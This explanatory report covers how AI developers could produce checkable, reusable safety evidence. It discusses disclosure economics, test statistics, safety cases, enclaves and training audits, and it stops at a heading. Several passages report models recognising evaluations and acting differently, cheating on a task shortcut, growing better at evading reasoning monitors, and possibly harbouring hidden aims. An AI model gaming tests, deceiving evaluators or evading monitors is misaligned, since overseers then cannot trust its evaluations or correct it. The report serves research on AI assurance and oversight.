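# Reusable, portable evidence of AI safety: making it, checking it, and using it with regulators and markets

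## What portable safety evidence is and why developers might want it

Portable safety evidence is a record that links a specific claim about an AI system's safety to evidence an outsider can check, in a form that several audiences can use without anyone redoing the work. Such a record is also called an assurance artefact. The word assurance comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation.

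Other trades have long had records like this. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the American practice to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat. In 1894 the country's fire underwriters founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety.

AI has much less evidence of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside testers of the leading models had only the access that any ordinary user has. Companies that allowed more usually did so under private contracts whose terms few outsiders saw. So a regulator, an insurer and a hospital that wants to buy an AI system must each take the company's word or investigate from scratch. Portable evidence would give all of them one record that they can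 check.

### Five kinds of support for a claim

A company could state on its website that its chatbot refuses requests to write malware, but nobody outside the company could check this. A reader who believes it is trusting both the company's honesty and its competence, since the company could be honest but mistaken.

A test result is a measurement under stated conditions. Suppose the chatbot refused 980 of 1,000 malware requests. Another tester can check that number by sending the same requests to the same version of the system with the same settings, if the company provides all three. Otherwise the reader has to trust that the company ran the test as described and did not run five tests and publish only the most favourable result. Even an exact rerun would not show whether the 1,000 requests resemble what a criminal would type. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about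 AI systems rarely gives enough detail to tell whether a result generalises or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings.

An outside auditor bases an opinion on material the public cannot see, such as internal documents, logs and interviews with staff. Almost nobody else has the access needed to repeat the enquiry, so readers have to trust that the auditor was competent, saw enough, and did not soften the verdict to please the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors, to illustrate what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

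A certificate is narrower than an opinion. The NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, defines it as an independent body's statement that a system has met pre-existing criteria. A reader can quickly confirm that the certificate is genuine and in date, but must trust the criteria, the body that applied them, and the assumption that the system on sale is still the one the body examined. The criteria matter most, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance", as the UK government puts it.

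A formal proof shows mathematically that a system meets a written specification, and a program can check it line by line. Anyone who has the proof and the checking program can verify it without trusting the company. They still have to trust the checking program, the specification, and the match between the mathematical description and the running software. The chatbot claim can't be proved this way because the specification would have to define malware, and nobody has a formula that picks out every piece of malware and nothing else. A proof could settle a smaller claim, for instance that the software around the model never delivers a reply that has skipped the safety filter. Testing would still be needed to find out whether the filter catches malware.

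These can depend on one another. A certificate may rest on an audit that rests on tests the developer ran itself, so the certificate's reader is still indirectly trusting the developer. A digital signature does not remove that dependence. An attestation, which is a signed statement that a named thing has a named property, lets the reader confirm who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true.

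### Four properties and four roles

The proposed record is standardised, independently checkable, reusable and portable. A record can easily have some of these properties without the others.

A standardised record has a fixed format and fixed meanings, so people can compare records and software can read them. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and American and Singaporean frameworks, and finds that all of them describe what organisations should assure but none sets a standard for the evidence. It proposes extending OSCAL, a format that security teams already use for compliance records.

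Evidence is independently checkable if someone other than the issuer can test the claim against it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes one of the stricter schemes, in which regulators and insurers would rely on bundles of stored evidence instead of vendors' attestations. Each file, and the bundle as a whole, gets a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents that changes if the contents change. Digests establish what evidence was on file on the day of the decision, but not whether a test report in the bundle was any good.

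A reusable record still counts as evidence next year, or for a modified system, under stated conditions. Several systems from 2026 can already check evidence mechanically, but checking a record doesn't settle whether it still applies. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) addresses when an old record may replace fresh work on a new version.

Safety evidence is portable when different audiences can use it. Software vendors, for example, give many customers the same SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the vendor's security controls. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that even well-formed AI records may be harder to reuse, because authorities interpret ideas such as acceptable risk and traceability differently. A record that satisfies a hospital in Leeds might not address what a regulator in Brussels needs to know.

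The record involves four roles. The developer builds the system and knows most about it. The issuer signs the record and answers for it. The relying party (a regulator, customer, insurer or investor) acts on it, and the enforcer penalises false records. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a regulator may both rely on records and punish false ones. A developer that signs its own record is also the issuer, and outsiders have most reason to doubt this arrangement. California provides for separate issuers called independent verification organisations, which the state designates to assess AI systems. A formally separate issuer may still have a conflict of interest, as in Dranove and Jin's example of stock analysts who rate a company while their own employer is underwriting its share offering.

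### The idea of a verifiable claim

In AI, the idea goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by some sixty contributors from companies, universities and think tanks. By then many technology companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. Its model was air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions behind a plane rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

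Brundage and colleagues listed ten recommendations for making claims about AI easier to check. Some concern institutions, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find safety flaws. Others concern software, such as audit trails, or hardware, such as secure chips. They also borrowed the assurance case from safety engineering. An assurance case is closely related to a safety case and uses a structured argument to link evidence to a claim. They argued that a developer has less reason to cut corners for fear of falling behind if it can confirm that its rivals are following good practice. Evidence of good practice is therefore useful beyond customers and regulators, because competitors could bargain over it.

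They wrote that not every important claim can be verified, and that being able to check claims would not be enough without governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Their definition covers only checkability, not who gets to see the evidence or how long a finding stays valid. The 2026 paper, which has the same lead author, addresses both. It argues against publishing everything, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. It also argues that a rigorous audit helps a developer find faults before they become incidents, gives it an advantage in procurement, makes insurance easier to get, and perhaps provides evidence to show a court.

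### Why silence becomes suspicious

Suppose three developers each sell an AI system. Buyers know the systems are worth 90, 60 and 30 to them but can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, 60, for any of them. Supplying a system costs its developer four fifths of that value, or 72, 48 and 24. The developer of the best system would lose money at 60, so it leaves the market. The remaining two systems are worth 45 on average, so buyers lower their offer to 45. That is less than the 48 it costs to supply the middle system, so its developer leaves too. Only the worst system is still on sale, at 30.

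Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained adverse selection using used cars, whose owners know their faults while buyers do not. He counted the honest business that never takes place as part of the harm, along with the losses of cheated buyers. Brundage and colleagues expect the same problem among AI developers, since a careful company has higher safety costs and a careless one can make similar claims for less.

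Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licensing, but each fits AI safety rather badly. Dranove and Jin observe that warranties often cover narrow matters such as complete failure, and buyers learn little from experience when they cannot trace a bad outcome to a defect. A customer who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble has probably learned very little about rare catastrophes.

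Another solution is for sellers to prove their claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller expects this and writes the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game, which he meant to cover both a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing its regulator.

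Suppose the three developers have already spent the money to build their systems and will sell at any price. If proof is free, the developer worth 90 proves its value, because buyers would otherwise assume it is worth the average of 60. Buyers then know that the other two average 45, so the developer worth 60 proves its value too. Buyers can infer that the last developer is worth 30 without seeing any documents from it.

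Now suppose proof costs 20. The best developer pays for it, because it nets 70 by proving and would get 45 if it stayed silent like the other two. The middle developer stays silent, because it gets 45 that way and would net 40 by proving. The worst developer also gets 45, which is 15 more than its system is worth, at the middle developer's expense.

| Worth if buyers knew | No proof possible | Free proof | Proof costs 20, buyers price silence at 45 | Proof costs 20, buyers price silence at 30 |
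|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 70 (proves) | 70 (proves) |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 (silent) | 40 (proves) |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 (silent) | 30 (silent) |

The last column is included because the outcome depends on what buyers assume at the start. If everyone begins silent and buyers revise their guesses as proofs appear, only the best developer discloses. If buyers already treat any silent developer as worth 30, the middle developer also discloses, because it gets 40 by proving and 30 by staying silent. Both outcomes are stable. A large customer or a regulator could therefore draw out more evidence by assuming the worst of silent developers from the start, even if proof got no cheaper.

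The table also gives a reason not to produce safety evidence at all. Together, the developers earn 180 when proof is impossible, 160 when one of them pays for it and 140 when two do, yet no system in the example becomes safer. The spending is worthwhile only if buyers put safer systems to better use, or if developers build safer systems because they can now earn more from them.

Fixed costs also fall hardest on small sellers. Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), describe a market for paintings that buyers value 50% more than their owners do. If appraisals are free, practically every owner gets one. If an appraisal costs $5,000, owners who value their paintings at less than $10,000 don't get one and can't sell. The NTIA reports a similar worry that mandatory certification or licensing before AI systems are released would favour companies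 already in the market.

Dranove and Jin reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and concluded that full voluntary disclosure often does not happen. The models suggest some reasons. Milgrom assumes that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding something, but buyers of AI mostly cannot distinguish a developer that is hiding a bad test from one that never ran the test. If proof is free again but each of the three developers has only an even chance of having tested its own system, the silent group mixes untested developers, whose systems are worth 60 on average, with the tested developer whose system is worth 30, in a ratio of three to one. Buyers then pay 52.5 for a silent developer's system, so the bad developer gets 22.5 more than its system is worth by withholding its result.

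Buyers also have limited attention. In a second version of the game, Milgrom lets the buyer absorb only a few of the seller's many pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable few. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything missing is no better than the worst item reported. Launch announcements with a handful of winning benchmark scores fit this pattern, though their readers may not be as sceptical about the missing results as Milgrom's buyer is.

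### What the proposal needs

The disclosure argument carries over to AI safety only under certain conditions, and developers, issuers and governments would have to create most of them.

1. A claim that evidence can settle. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can check this, because nobody has fixed what "best" means. "Our model is safe" has the same defect, and Brundage and colleagues thought vagueness of this sort was perhaps the most serious obstacle to verifying claims about AI.

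2. Evidence that is hard to fake. Sellers in the models can hide things but cannot lie. A real developer can write an easy test, train the model on the answers or edit the log.

3. A record that stays true. A sealed box of apples holds the same number tomorrow. An AI system changes with each update to the model or the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to carry validity conditions, meaning stated circumstances that must still hold for it to count.

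4. An audience that acts on it. If buyers pay 60 to everyone, proof or no proof, the developer that spends 20 on evidence has thrown the money away.

5. A penalty for lying. Suppose proof is free and the developer worth 30 forges evidence that it is worth 90. The forgery brings in an extra 60. If investigators catch one forgery in ten and the forger keeps the sale price either way, the fine has to exceed 600 before honesty pays better, which is twenty times what the system is worth.

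## Writing a safety claim that evidence can settle

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for its users, and advertises that the agent complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on this claim, because they might test different versions of the agent or disagree about whether writing half of a working virus counts as compliance. To prevent this, the company has to state seven things.

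| Part of the claim | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| System | Agent 4.1, with digests of the model, its instructions, its safety filter and its settings |
| Property | Supplying working code for anything on a published list of harmful uses |
| Conditions | Single requests in English, one attempt each, chosen at random from a stated pool |
| Measure | The share of requests where two reviewers with a published marking guide find that the agent complied |
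| Threshold | Below 1% |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if any digest changes |

A safety claim needs to name the system tested, because a developer may test something other than what it sells. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list the possibilities: a copy saved during training, a copy the developer changed to refuse less, a stand-in, or the version that customers use. They want researchers to state which one they tested, in what environment, with which filters and monitors running, and what uncertainty remains.

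The measure can also mislead, especially if the company uses another AI model to mark the replies. If that model misses half of the harmful replies, a test with no recorded failures that would otherwise support a limit of 1% supports a limit of only 2%.

### How many tests the claim needs

If the agent complies with exactly 1% of the requests in the pool, it refuses *n* independent requests in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. An agent that complies with 1% or more would therefore refuse all 299 less than 5% of the time, so 299 refusals and no failures support "below 1%" at 95% confidence. For other small thresholds, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the threshold, so a claim of fewer than one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

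Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628, provided the company decides beforehand how many to allow. Even a good agent will often fail the test. One that complies with only 0.5% of requests, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Its developer will be tempted to run the test again, but repeated runs also help developers with worse agents. An agent that complies with exactly 1% of requests has about an even chance of at least one clean run in fourteen. The company therefore has to commit to one test in advance or publish every run.

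The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 requests are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the agent treats every wording alike, the company has run only 30 trials. Thirty refusals support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Drawing 300,000 requests from the pool instead of 299 would still not test the agent on requests unlike those in the pool. Suppose the agent refuses everything in the pool, but 5% of real attackers split a harmful job into ten innocent-looking tasks, and the agent completes 60% of those jobs. It then complies with 3% of all harmful requests, three times the advertised limit.

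The number of attempts also matters. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review of AI risk management, reports that skilled attackers with ten tries still get past models' safeguards about half the time. If each attempt against an agent has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed.

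Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from real use. In July 2026 OpenAI described failures that led it to pause internal use of a new model for long tasks. It turned those failures into new tests and found that improvement on the tests led to safer behaviour in production. This method works for kinds of failure that have already happened.

### Which claims are easiest to settle

The coding agent's developer might make five kinds of claim, listed here from the easiest to settle to the hardest.

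| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran: "Agent 4.1 wrote this code" | A digest of the running model that matches the digest on record | Whether the computer reported the digest honestly |
| How the company trained it: "We trained it to refuse requests for malware" | Training logs, data, and copies of the model from before and after | Whether the logs are complete, since few outsiders could afford to repeat the training |
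| How it behaved on tests: "It refused all 299 requests" | The requests, replies and marking guide, so that others can rerun the test | How it behaves on other requests |
| How the company operates: "Staff review every alert within an hour" | Documents, interviews and spot checks | Whether staff keep doing so after the checks end |
| How much harm will follow: "It will not cause serious damage" | Forecasts that draw on everything above, and later incident records | Most of the answer |

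The ranking assumes that outsiders can get the evidence, which is often untrue. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that developers almost never release the systems they used to train a model to behave well, so outsiders can rarely check claims about training. They also find an "evidential inversion", in which researchers publish code and test sets for results that matter little, such as image recognition scores, while a company may conclude that its model poses no unacceptable risk without giving a traceable method. They cite a 2025 index of developers' transparency in which the average score was 40 out of 100.

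Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often do not connect a model's capabilities to real-world effects, so the level of risk a company accepts has to be inferred from its actions. This also makes claims about harm hard to settle.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, require each paper that makes safety claims to list them. Authors would publish the evidence where that is safe, and a confidential panel would examine the rest. If the panel cannot see the evidence either, authors could mention the claim as context but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. For the coding agent, a company that keeps its malware requests secret even from the panel could write that its internal tests raised no concerns, but would have to drop the 1% figure.

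A conference can't control what companies publish on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the credibility of peer review. That is true of some claims, but it leaves out the launch documents, which customers are more likely to read.

### Joining small claims into a safety case

A hospital choosing a software agent cares more about whether the agent is safe enough for its own programmers to use than about how often it refuses 299 particular requests. A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this argument from true-or-false claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them.

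The hospital's top claim might rest on four smaller ones:

- The agent complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests.
- A filter blocks 90% of the harmful code that the agent does produce.
- The agent cannot reach patient records.
- Staff can shut it down within an hour.

Laying the case out this way lets a reader challenge the reasoning as well as the evidence. The first two claims together show that harmful code gets through on fewer than 0.1% of requests only if the filter's failures are unrelated to the agent's, because only then can the two rates be multiplied. If the same disguise works on both, the limit stays near 1%. Test errors also add up. If each of the four claims rests on a test with a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, the chance that at least one test gives the hospital a wrong result could be as high as 20%.

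A case of this kind is under way at OpenAI, where the evaluation company Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the case's four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have spotted one. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

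Lee and colleagues explain that the method is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft or nuclear plants because engineers design an aircraft to a specification, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A supplier may also change a model that another company has built on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that a customer who buys a model does not get the monitoring that the developer's safety case relied on. It recommends that developers supply component safety cases, each valid only for an identified configuration, for customers to build into their own.

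In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the adoption of safety cases as limited and inconsistent, and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. Several leading developers did refer to safety cases, for example to justify the protections they would add once a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Their update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls matched real outcomes. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By November, it listed them among the new processes it had introduced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

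### Combining claims automatically

People have usually written safety cases by hand, which is slow for software that changes every week. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, in which software would assemble safety cases from machine-readable records called formal safety assertions. For the coding agent, the six fields of a record would be an identifier for the property, a description in plain English, the metric, the value (0 failures in 299), the evidence (a digest of the agent and a link to the test logs), and the context, such as software versions and the request pool.

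The six fields don't include a threshold. A separate policy sets it, so a bank and a games studio could apply different limits to the same assertion. The basic format also lacks fields for confidence and expiry, although Zhao suggests extending the value field to hold confidence intervals.

Three kinds of rule then determine what the assertions imply for a larger system. Propagation carries an assertion through a change and may alter it. For example, a dataset may contain no personal information, but a model that learned from sensitive data might reproduce it, so the rule replaces a yes-or-no statement about the data with a measured score for the model's resistance to memorising. Aggregation combines the assertions of parallel parts. In Zhao's example, two image classifiers that vote together score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, and the pair gets the lower score. Dependency makes one assertion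 conditional on others. A chatbot, for instance, counts as truthful only if its documents are accurate and its search tool finds the right ones.

Zhao demonstrates the framework on one chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy and gains 2,000 at 80%, so the software calculates an overall accuracy of 92%. After release, monitoring finds that the share of wrong answers has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires less than 3%, so the system alerts engineers. It also restores the previous version because the rate has passed 4%.

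Zhao offers this as an illustration of the workflow, and it shows that the parts fit together. It doesn't compare the workflow with ordinary practice or check that the calculated values are right. The rules can also give wrong values. If half of users' questions concern the new documents, users get 87.5% accuracy, not 92%. The accuracy of two voting classifiers can also fall below the lower of their individual scores. Classifiers that are right on 80% and 60% of images may both be right on only 40%, and an unlucky tie-break could pick the wrong answer on all the rest.

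### Claims about what a model lacks

Some of the most important claims are about absence, such as "the agent has no hidden aim to plant weaknesses in its users' code". *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of behaviour can't support these claims. A model that conceals an aim whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model without the aim. The paper calls a claim fragile, though it may still be true, if independent testers cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the step to the conclusion.

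Seth and Sankarapu's May 2026 paper compares 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments with the access that independent testers routinely get. In each of the seven they examine most closely, at least one claim requires more access than that. They rate California's frontier AI law, SB 53, among the worst matches, because it concerns catastrophic capabilities while testers mostly see only outputs. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the legal texts.

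Their remedy is to look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a trial with three lines of evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the behaviour disappears, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside body would set minimum scores in advance. The verifier would repeat the work inside a sealed area of a processor and publish the result even if the work failed to reproduce.

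The probe results are less reassuring when deception is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe with those error rates raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one. The trial is also less ambitious than the argument behind it. Ordinary tests can already partly examine its sample claim, that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A claim about hidden aims is much harder to reduce to something a tester can mark right or wrong. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and the smaller experiments are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that the full set is not feasible for the largest models.

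They think the strongest objection to their plan is that a probe might reproduce perfectly and still track something irrelevant. They answer that the three methods are unlikely to mislead in the same way, and that governments should demand narrower claims if the trial fails. They would also change their minds if behavioural tests began routinely catching hidden aims before release.

### Models that recognise tests

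The argument about hidden aims matters more because models can increasingly tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

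The models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the tests and real sessions were only approximately matched. Part of the gap seems to come from how the models interpreted the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick.

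A smaller experiment found the opposite effect. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some runs included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. Together with OpenAI's study, it suggests that nobody can correct test scores by a standard amount, because the error can go in either direction.

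Developers more readily report how often models notice they are being tested than how noticing changes the models' behavior. Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

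The ability is hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that models can rank differently depending on which model wrote the sample conversations from ordinary use, and that a question that draws out awareness well in one model can do little better than chance in another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

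### What a narrow claim is still worth

Test results can still be useful. Although the warnings test got the level wrong, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models with better scores on it still tended to do better in production. For the coding agent, "version 4.2 complies less often than version 4.1" may therefore be a safer claim than "below 1%", although six models and one test are weak evidence for a general rule.

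Testing can provide some evidence even for a claim about a hidden aim, as long as some models with that aim would reveal it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent plants weaknesses in code, and that a test would catch half of the agents that do. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If a review of the agent's real work also catches half, independently of the test, and finds nothing, the chance falls below 3%. Seth and Sankarapu are right about the extreme case of perfect concealment, where the test leaves the chance at 10%. They also accept that tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as bias or the presence of a capability.

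Anthropic takes a similar position in its 2026 risk report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company considers more realistic tests useful but insufficient, and intends to keep parallel lines of argument. These help only if one can fail without the others failing too. If an agent recognises two tests in the same way, the second adds little evidence.

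A claim about the software around the agent need not depend on how the agent behaves. If the hospital's network gives the agent no route to patient records, engineers can confirm this by inspecting the network, and for some software they can supply a formal proof. Seth and Sankarapu note that this approach, which researchers call AI control, limits the risk only while the protective arrangements hold. A hospital that later connects the agent to its records system has to make a new claim.

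## Producing evidence that a machine can check

Suppose the company that sells the coding agent reports 299 refusals in 299 requests. A hospital that doubts the figure could rerun the test if it had the agent and the requests. The company won't hand over the agent, because anyone with a copy of its weights (its parameters) could use it for free. An outside tester has reason to hold back the requests, because a developer that sees them can train the agent to refuse exactly those.

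In May 2026 the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on this problem for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Their report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), covers several ways for outsiders to get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to the weights. Sealed hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and formal proofs all give results that a program can check. The hospital then has to trust something other than the company's word, such as a chip maker or a written specification.

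### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The processor can also sign a list of digests of the software it loaded there, using a secret key designed to stay inside the chip.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test around this hardware. For the coding agent, it would work like this:

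1. The tester and a regulator agree on the requests and the marking program.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement linking the key to that software, and the company and the tester both check it.
3. The company encrypts the agent with the key and uploads it. The tester does the same with the requests and the marking program, so neither party sees the other's files.
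4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the final score.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and digests of the agent, the requests and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.
6. Customers use the agent inside another enclave, which checks the agent's digest against the log before starting and signs every reply.

An ordinary test report has nothing like step 6, which ties the agent on sale to the agent in the test.

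Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. They used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it by rounding its weights to 4 bits. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's 12 cents. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor outside the enclave with the GPU. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times once they can use enclaves with a GPU.

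If the 299 requests and their replies average 1,024 tokens each, the test would take 46 hours and cost about $18 on the prototype, compared with 25 minutes and 37 cents on the GPU. Any company could afford $18, but model size is a bigger obstacle. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and according to the AViD report, current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running or training such models at scale.

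Compressing a model also means that the test result describes the compressed copy rather than the original. The compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The design lets an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the copy came from the original, so a company can test the copy and sell the original. The signature doesn't show that the two versions refuse the same requests, so the hospital should ask for a test of the version it is buying.

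The hospital also has to trust the chip maker, how it protects its keys, and the published software inside the enclave. Published attacks on this kind of hardware weaken the guarantee. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust most. This makes the score harder to fake but the agent easier to steal, because breaking into any one enclave would expose the agent.

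Even if an enclave works perfectly, a company could repeat the test until a borderline agent passed and publish only that score. The public log would prevent this only if it recorded each test when the test started.

### Rechecking a sample of the training

Outsiders who can't afford to repeat all of a company's training may still be able to repeat a random part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. A client sends its data to a cloud provider, never sees the weights, and wants to know whether the provider did the training it promised.

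AFTUNE divides a model's training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. The provider first publishes a digest of the starting model, then records the numbers that enter and leave every block and sends the client their digests. After training, the client picks some blocks, and an enclave recomputes each one from its recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Each block's outputs are the next block's inputs, so together the blocks cover the whole training.

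Recording all this slowed training by 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18–36% for an 8-billion-parameter one. It also took 131–304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes.

If a provider fakes 100 of 1,000 blocks, a client that checks ten at random has a 65% chance of catching it. The odds depend on how many blocks the cheating touches, as Jin and colleagues calculate for the smaller model:

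| What the provider does | What the client checks | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 99% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% of blocks, at random | 36% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 98% |
| Alters 10% of the weights in one step | 50% of blocks, at random | 50% |

A provider that alters weights in one step is hard to catch because all of its tampering is in a single block, so a client worried about this has to check nearly everything.

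Different machines also round numbers differently, so the enclave has to accept small mismatches. Jin and colleagues applied the same method to replies from a finished model, using a common low-precision number format. Rounding errors were often about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer, so the checks could miss an attack. A more precise format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

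*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does without an enclave by letting the auditor see the model. The provider seals its training records before anyone draws the random sample, and the auditor directs more of the checks to steps whose statistics look odd. This cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When the provider skipped updates instead, the records looked ordinary, and the method took 38% longer than purely random checks. The researchers chose the number of checks knowing which tampering they had planted, whereas a real auditor would have to guess how many to run.

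Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, had earlier used a security chip found in most servers to tie a fine-tuned model to digests of its code and training data. Their prototype couldn't tell whether the data was poisoned, and Xia and colleagues don't cover harmful data that the client has agreed to either. So for the coding agent, these methods could support the claim "we fine-tuned it on this dataset of refusals". Checking whether that dataset taught the agent to refuse malware requests takes a test of the finished agent.

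### Zero-knowledge proofs

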